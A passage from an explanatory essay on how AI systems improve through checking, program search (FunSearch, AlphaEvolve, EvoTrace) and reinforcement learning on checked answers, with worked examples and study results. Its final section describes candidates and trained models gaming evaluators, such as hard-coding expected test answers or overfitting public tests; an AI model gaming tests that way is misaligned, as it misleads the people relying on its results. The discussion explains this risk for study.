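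Checking may work best near the end. In preliminary single runs with MiniMax-M2.7, using a larger group of alternatives and no trained checker, checking only the final steps solved 76.6% of tasks. Checking every fifth step solved 75.0% and involved checking about five times as many steps.

### Changes whose effect is partly random

A model can't predict the effect of every code change by tracing. For example, a researcher might try to improve a machine-learning program by changing the learning rate or the way the data is cleaned. The effect of either change builds up over too many training steps to write out, so a model has to rely on what happened in similar experiments.

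Even a correct prediction may look wrong, because two runs of the same program can give different scores. Suppose one of two ideas is better by half a point on average, but chance moves the score of each run by a standard deviation of one point. If the researcher runs each idea once, the better idea will get the higher score only 64% of the time, so a predictor that always picked the better idea would appear to be right only 64% of the time. Averaging 16 runs of each idea would raise this to 92%. An accuracy figure for predicting experiments therefore means little without the number of runs behind each result.

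### Where tests fail to capture correctness

An ordinary program usually gives the same result each time it runs, but a faulty one can still pass a test, as the price-adding function did on an empty list. A model can therefore predict a test's result correctly without knowing whether the code is correct.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often patches that pass the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified are still wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed all the hidden tests for 85.0% of the 500 tasks. The researchers then had language models look for mistakes in those patches by writing new tests. A new test counted only if the developers' patch passed it and the patch from Opus failed it. Afterward, only 58.2% of the tasks still had a patch with no known failure, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed the hidden tests failed a new one.

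Some of these patches may be acceptable, because a bug report does not always specify how a program should behave in unusual cases, and the developers' choice may not be the only reasonable one. But the search could also have missed real faults. When Cai and colleagues compared Java repairs with the developers' versions by hand, they also found some that passed every test without fixing the bug.

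Tests that a model writes itself are not a dependable substitute. In that study, a new test counted as useful only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' repaired version. 30.5% of Claude's tests, 34.6% of DeepSeek's and 48.4% of GPT-5's did both.

A formal specification is a stricter standard than a set of tests. It states what a program must do in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof. The proof then covers every input that the specification allows, including those that no test uses. One of the 500 tasks concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which was cutting off the tops of some histograms. The specification for the box around the chart has two main parts:

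- every point of the chart lies inside the box;
- each side of the box touches at least one point.

Without the second part, an enormous box would satisfy the specification, and the chart would be a speck in the middle.

Ma and colleagues used language models, guided by the developers' patches and the hidden tests, to write a specification for each of the 500 tasks. A proof-checking program had to accept the correct code and reject the original faulty code. It also had to reject most versions of the correct code with a single mutation, which tests whether the specification rules out small mistakes. Some steps rely on evidence other than proof. For example, the proofs are about a translation of the Python code, and the researchers used random inputs and language models to check that the translation matches the original.

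They then gave Opus different kinds of help with the tasks. The figures with formal specifications are averages over three proof systems.

| Help given to Opus | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| Which functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% |
| A proof-checking program, with Opus writing its own specification | 84.8% |

A precise statement of what the code should do helped much more than knowing where to change it. Checking a patch against a specification Opus wrote itself didn't help. In a separate test, language models judged only 56% of the specifications Opus wrote to be adequate. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of the behaviour that the bug report required, and a proof can't reveal a mistake in behaviour that the specification leaves out.

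Specifications in structured English also helped Opus pass the tests. With them, 97.8% of its patches passed, but only 80.0% both passed and had no failures in the search for new failing tests. With formal specifications, 94.2% passed the tests and had a valid proof. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. However, the two groups of patches went through different checks, and the researchers do not report searching for new tests that the patches with proofs would fail.

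## Using real outcomes: running the change and training on the result

When a computer can run a candidate solution, nobody has to predict whether a change helped. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, test each change a language model proposes and build on the ones that score well, without altering the model. Reinforcement learning on checked answers instead trains the model on the results to improve its later attempts.

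### How FunSearch works

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch on several open problems, including the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings add up to zero when we add them position by position and drop multiples of 3. With two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 02 would break the rule, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 00. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each length, and mathematicians know the answer only up to six digits.

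FunSearch doesn't ask the model for the strings. It asks for a short Python function that gives each string a priority. A fixed program then goes through the strings from the highest priority to the lowest and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The size of the resulting set is the function's score. The search repeats these steps:

1. FunSearch takes two earlier functions from a database, favoring high scores and short code.
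2. It puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first, labels them as versions 0 and 1, and adds the opening line of version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new function and measures the set it produces.
5. FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or give invalid results, and stores the rest with their scores.

The prompt turns improving a function into a text-prediction task, because a better function is a natural continuation of a series in which each version is better than the last.

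FunSearch chooses which functions to build on by grouping those with identical results and picking a group with the same softmax that language models use for tokens, with each group's score divided by a temperature. Lower-scoring functions therefore still get some use. This matters because the path to a better solution may start from a candidate that looks worse, as in the sliding-tile puzzle. FunSearch also runs several separate populations. Every four hours, it clears the worse half and restarts each one from the best function in one of the other populations.

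With eight digits, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any previously known. Experiments used around a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 experiments found a set of that size.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The rules FunSearch found do this only when the item leaves almost no gap, and otherwise put it in a bin that will have more space left. This avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. On simulated problems with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

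### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system with the same basic loop. The model usually proposes edits to an existing program instead of writing a new function, and its prompt can include scores, earlier results and background reading.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function, up to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
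| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Better results |

To save time, Google's AlphaEvolve can test a candidate on easy cases first and continue to harder ones only if the candidate does well. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

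### Do the model's proposals beat random changes?

In these systems, the evaluator determines which candidates are good, so a model could contribute without having learned anything about which changes help. But the number of evaluations the search needs depends on how often a proposal is an improvement. If a program needs 20 improvements in a row, the search will take about 200,000 evaluations when one proposal in 10,000 is an improvement, but about 1,000 when one in 50 is. A model that beats random changes must therefore have implicitly learned something about which changes help, although part of this may only be how to write code that runs.

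Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that the model's suggestions are more effective than the random ones used in genetic programming, an older method in which people have to design suitable mutations for each problem. But they think the model used little information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models in the same search loop. The tasks were finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, improving prompts, fitting equations to data and designing rules for bin packing. Each run had 30 rounds of 10 proposals, and all models started each task from the same candidates. The table gives average scores, scaled to make the tasks comparable. The first column is for the best of 12 direct attempts.

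| Model | Direct attempts | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 59.3 |

Mistral 24B finished first, although several models did better on direct attempts. Everything in the loop except the proposals was the same, so these differences must come from the proposals or from chance, which could matter with only two runs per task.

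The best predictor of a model's final score was how often its valid proposals beat the candidates it had been given. This link is partly built in, since a search that improves often usually ends with a higher score. But the results rule out some other explanations. Models that proposed more unusual candidates did no better, and those that made larger changes did worse, apparently because large changes were less often improvements.

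For more direct evidence, Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced some of one model's proposals with those of another that was about as good at direct attempts but improved candidates less often. The more proposals they replaced, the worse the search did on routes and bin packing. The effect on prompts was weaker and less consistent.

These comparisons show that some models are better than others at choosing changes that help, but not how much better any of them does than random changes. For routes, testing this would take little compute. A program could reverse 300 randomly chosen stretches of a route, one at a time, and keep each reversal that shortens the route.

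### What the edits change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected the full records of 121 searches in a dataset named EvoTrace. The dataset contains more than 10,000 edits, from four search systems and five language models, across 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and one edit could belong to several.

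| Type of edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes a number or setting | A slightly different cooling rate |
| Local refinement | Adjusts part of a routine | A bonus for positions at the boundary |
| Architectural change | Replaces a central method | A formula in place of trying many sizes |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones | A new way to swap items |
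| Efficiency | Gets the same result faster | A partial sort in place of a full one |
| Bug fix | Corrects a fault | A check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | Removes a component | No final round of random changes |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing what it does | A definition moved to an earlier line |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library | A library for numerical optimisation |

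Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an increase were 3.58 times as high for edits that changed an external dependency as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural edits. If 20% of other edits raised the score, these ratios would mean success rates of about 47%, 29% and 28%. The estimate for dependency edits is the least certain, because it comes from only 104 edits and the model's labels for this type agreed poorly with a person's.

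The share of all edits that raise the score depends on the task and how far the search has got. GEPA, one of the four systems, provides a rough estimate because it rejects weak candidates outright. It kept 429 of 2,137 programs, or 20%, though it doesn't decide which programs to keep by whether they score higher on the full task.

The models also proposed many lines that the search had already dropped. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. In one search, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and a later edit changed it back. Further edits then removed and restored 0.99992 again. Restoring a line can sensibly undo a harmful change, but repeated reversals suggest that the model can't tell which value is better and that its prompt doesn't show what happened last time.

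Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the models' edits with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method that uses no knowledge of programming. They took programs from partway through the mathematics searches and had a language model choose which numbers to tune and their ranges. The optimiser then tried 24 combinations. On 13 of 15 programs, it matched or beat the best score from the whole original search. So at least for adjusting numbers, many of the language models' later proposals were no better than a generic method. But the optimiser could not have written the programs it started from, so the models' knowledge seems to matter more for a program's structure than for its settings.

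Luck also affects whether a search finds a better program. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best score in a search and gave each one to a model ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original program's score and typically reached 76% of it.

### Training on checked answers, step by step

FunSearch's model never changes, so what it finds out about one problem doesn't help it with the next. Reinforcement learning on checked answers puts some of that information into the network's weights. In GRPO, the common method mentioned earlier, each update works roughly as follows:

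1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem.
2. An evaluator gives each attempt 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average result from each attempt's result and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each attempt a weight.
4. The program adjusts the network to make the tokens in attempts with positive weights more likely and those in attempts with negative weights less likely.

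Suppose a model makes four attempts at writing the loop for the price-adding function, and one is correct. The average result is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt therefore has a weight of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25/0.43 = −0.58.

| Loop | Probability before | Attempts | Result | Weight per attempt | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
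| `range(len(prices) - 1)` | 50% | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 38% |
| `range(1, len(prices))` | 25% | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 22% |
| `range(len(prices))` | 25% | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 39% |

For simplicity, the last column treats each loop as a single token. The update changes each loop's raw score, the number that goes into the softmax, by the sum of that loop's weights divided by four. The correct loop's score rises by 0.43, while the other two scores fall by 0.29 and 0.14. In practice, an attempt may have thousands of tokens, and developers limit how far one update can move the model.

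The model still produces one token at a time. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as next-token training on the model's own guesses, with each guess weighted by its reward. The model no longer has to match what somebody wrote, and a mistake gets a negative weight however common it is.

Every token in a successful attempt gets the same weight, including any mistakes the model later corrected. Over many attempts, however, a step's average weight reflects its effect on the chance of success. Suppose a model is equally likely to take either of two steps, and it succeeds 60% of the time after one and 20% after the other. Its chance of success before the step is 40%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average weights are +0.2 and −0.2, which are the changes the two steps make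 to that chance. So this training supplies the information that finished text usually leaves out, though it may take many attempts to separate a step's effect from luck.

The method also needs some successes to start from. If all four attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, so the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all four attempts 96% of the time.

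### Does this training add ability?

Since the training strengthens attempts that the model already makes, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. One way to find out is to compare the base model and the trained model over many attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
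|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training on outcomes can make a model much better with one attempt, but also make it lose some solutions that the base model could find. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and co-authors (2025) reported that trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models did better when both had many. They concluded that the training made models better at sampling solutions they could already produce, and did not give them new ways of reasoning.

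The token-swapping experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, described earlier, suggests the same thing, because the base model needed the trained model's choice at only about 4% of positions.

There are good reasons to doubt the stronger conclusion that the training adds nothing. A model given many attempts can get credit for lucky answers. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Guessing is much less likely to produce a program that passes many tests or a proof that a computer accepts.

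Some trained models also solve problems that their base models did not. The model that Setlur and colleagues trained solved problems that the original model had failed 256 times. The original model may still have had a small chance of solving them, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 in a row 77% of the time. But a solution that rare is of little practical use.

Improving single steps can also let a model produce full solutions that the base model would almost never produce. Suppose a base model gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time. It would complete all ten once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its success at each step to 90%, it would complete all ten 35% of the time. The base model could technically already sample the full solution, since a softmax gives every text some probability, but too rarely for anyone to see it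 in practice.

### A case where selection is enough

Tsilivis and colleagues built a task in which the source of the improvement is clear. The model receives 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. Some training examples give only the final answer, while others give the running product after each number. For the five numbers 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the two kinds of answer are:

```
short   -1
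long     1  -1   1   1  -1
```

A network can easily learn the long answers, since each step needs only the previous product and one new number. The short ones are very hard to learn because the network has to combine all 50 numbers at once. When a quarter of the examples were long, models trained by next-token prediction learned to write correct long answers a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, they wrote short answers, which were correct only half the time. Their accuracy when sampling was therefore 25% + ½ × 75% = 62.5%.

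When the program always picked the most probable token, however, accuracy stayed near 50%, even after more than 12 million training examples. The reason is a choice the model makes after its first token. Let *p* be the share of long examples. The first token matches the first number in all the long answers and, by chance, in half of the short ones. Once the model has written that token, the probability that the answer continues is

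p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

With *p* = 0.25, this is 0.4, so stopping is more likely and the model always stops. It continues only if *p* is above 1/3, which is also the threshold Tsilivis and colleagues found in their experiments.

Reinforcement learning fixed the problem almost immediately, raising accuracy to 100%. The same formula shows why. Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so training the model only on its correct attempts raises the share of long answers from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). One round raises it from 25% to 40%, which is already past the threshold. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so even a model that began with 1% long answers would pass the threshold in six rounds.

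The base model could already solve this task without further training, since a majority vote among 101 of its sampled answers would be right over 99% of the time. The example shows how selection alone can turn a score no better than chance into a perfect one, and why training on checked answers often makes a model's answers longer. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same behaviour in multiplication and in Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long maths solutions. But their theory assumes that the training text contains some correct worked solutions, so it doesn't settle what happens on problems without such text.

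### What the combined systems achieve

Systems that combine prediction, reinforcement learning and long reasoning are now very good at problems with checkable answers. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the problem set and then solved the one problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

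A newer result goes beyond problems with known answers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (October 2026) published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

These successes make it hard to argue that a system which writes one token at a time can't solve difficult problems, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible. Reinforcement learning could not have produced them from an untrained network, because a network choosing at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Training on next-token prediction first has to make correct answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to reward them. To measure how much each stage adds, researchers would need to test Astra's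 base model on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and amount of reasoning.

### When the evaluator is missing or can be gamed

All of this depends on an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand, since AlphaEvolve can't run those. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when the evaluator gives a graded score. They considered theorem proving unsuitable because it was unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right. Without such a score, the search would get no signal that a change had brought it closer to a complete proof.

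People usually have to write the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the unstated constraints and the rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. People therefore still supply some of the knowledge about which changes count as improvements, as they did for the General Problem Solver.

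A search can also find candidates that score well without being correct. If the only test for the price-adding function is the list 3, 4, 5, then a function that always returns 12 passes. A search that favors short programs, as FunSearch does, would rank it above the correct loop. With reinforcement learning, the model could learn to hard-code expected answers and do the same on other problems.

EvoTrace measures this risk on programming tasks from contests that have public tests and a separate private set. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 cases in which a search had used the public score, and ran the first and final programs on the private tests. Nine had improved on both sets, but another nine had become worse on the private one. On one problem, one search system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and another lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests.

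Private tests can reveal this kind of failure if nobody uses them to guide the search. An exact check is better where one exists. A program can confirm that no three strings in a proposed cap set add up to zero, and any set that passes is a cap set, however the search found it. No such check exists for a business plan or a theory that would take years to test. Developers can have a language model grade the candidates, as AlphaEvolve optionally does for qualities such as simplicity, but the search then again relies on predicted effects and can exploit the grader's mistakes.
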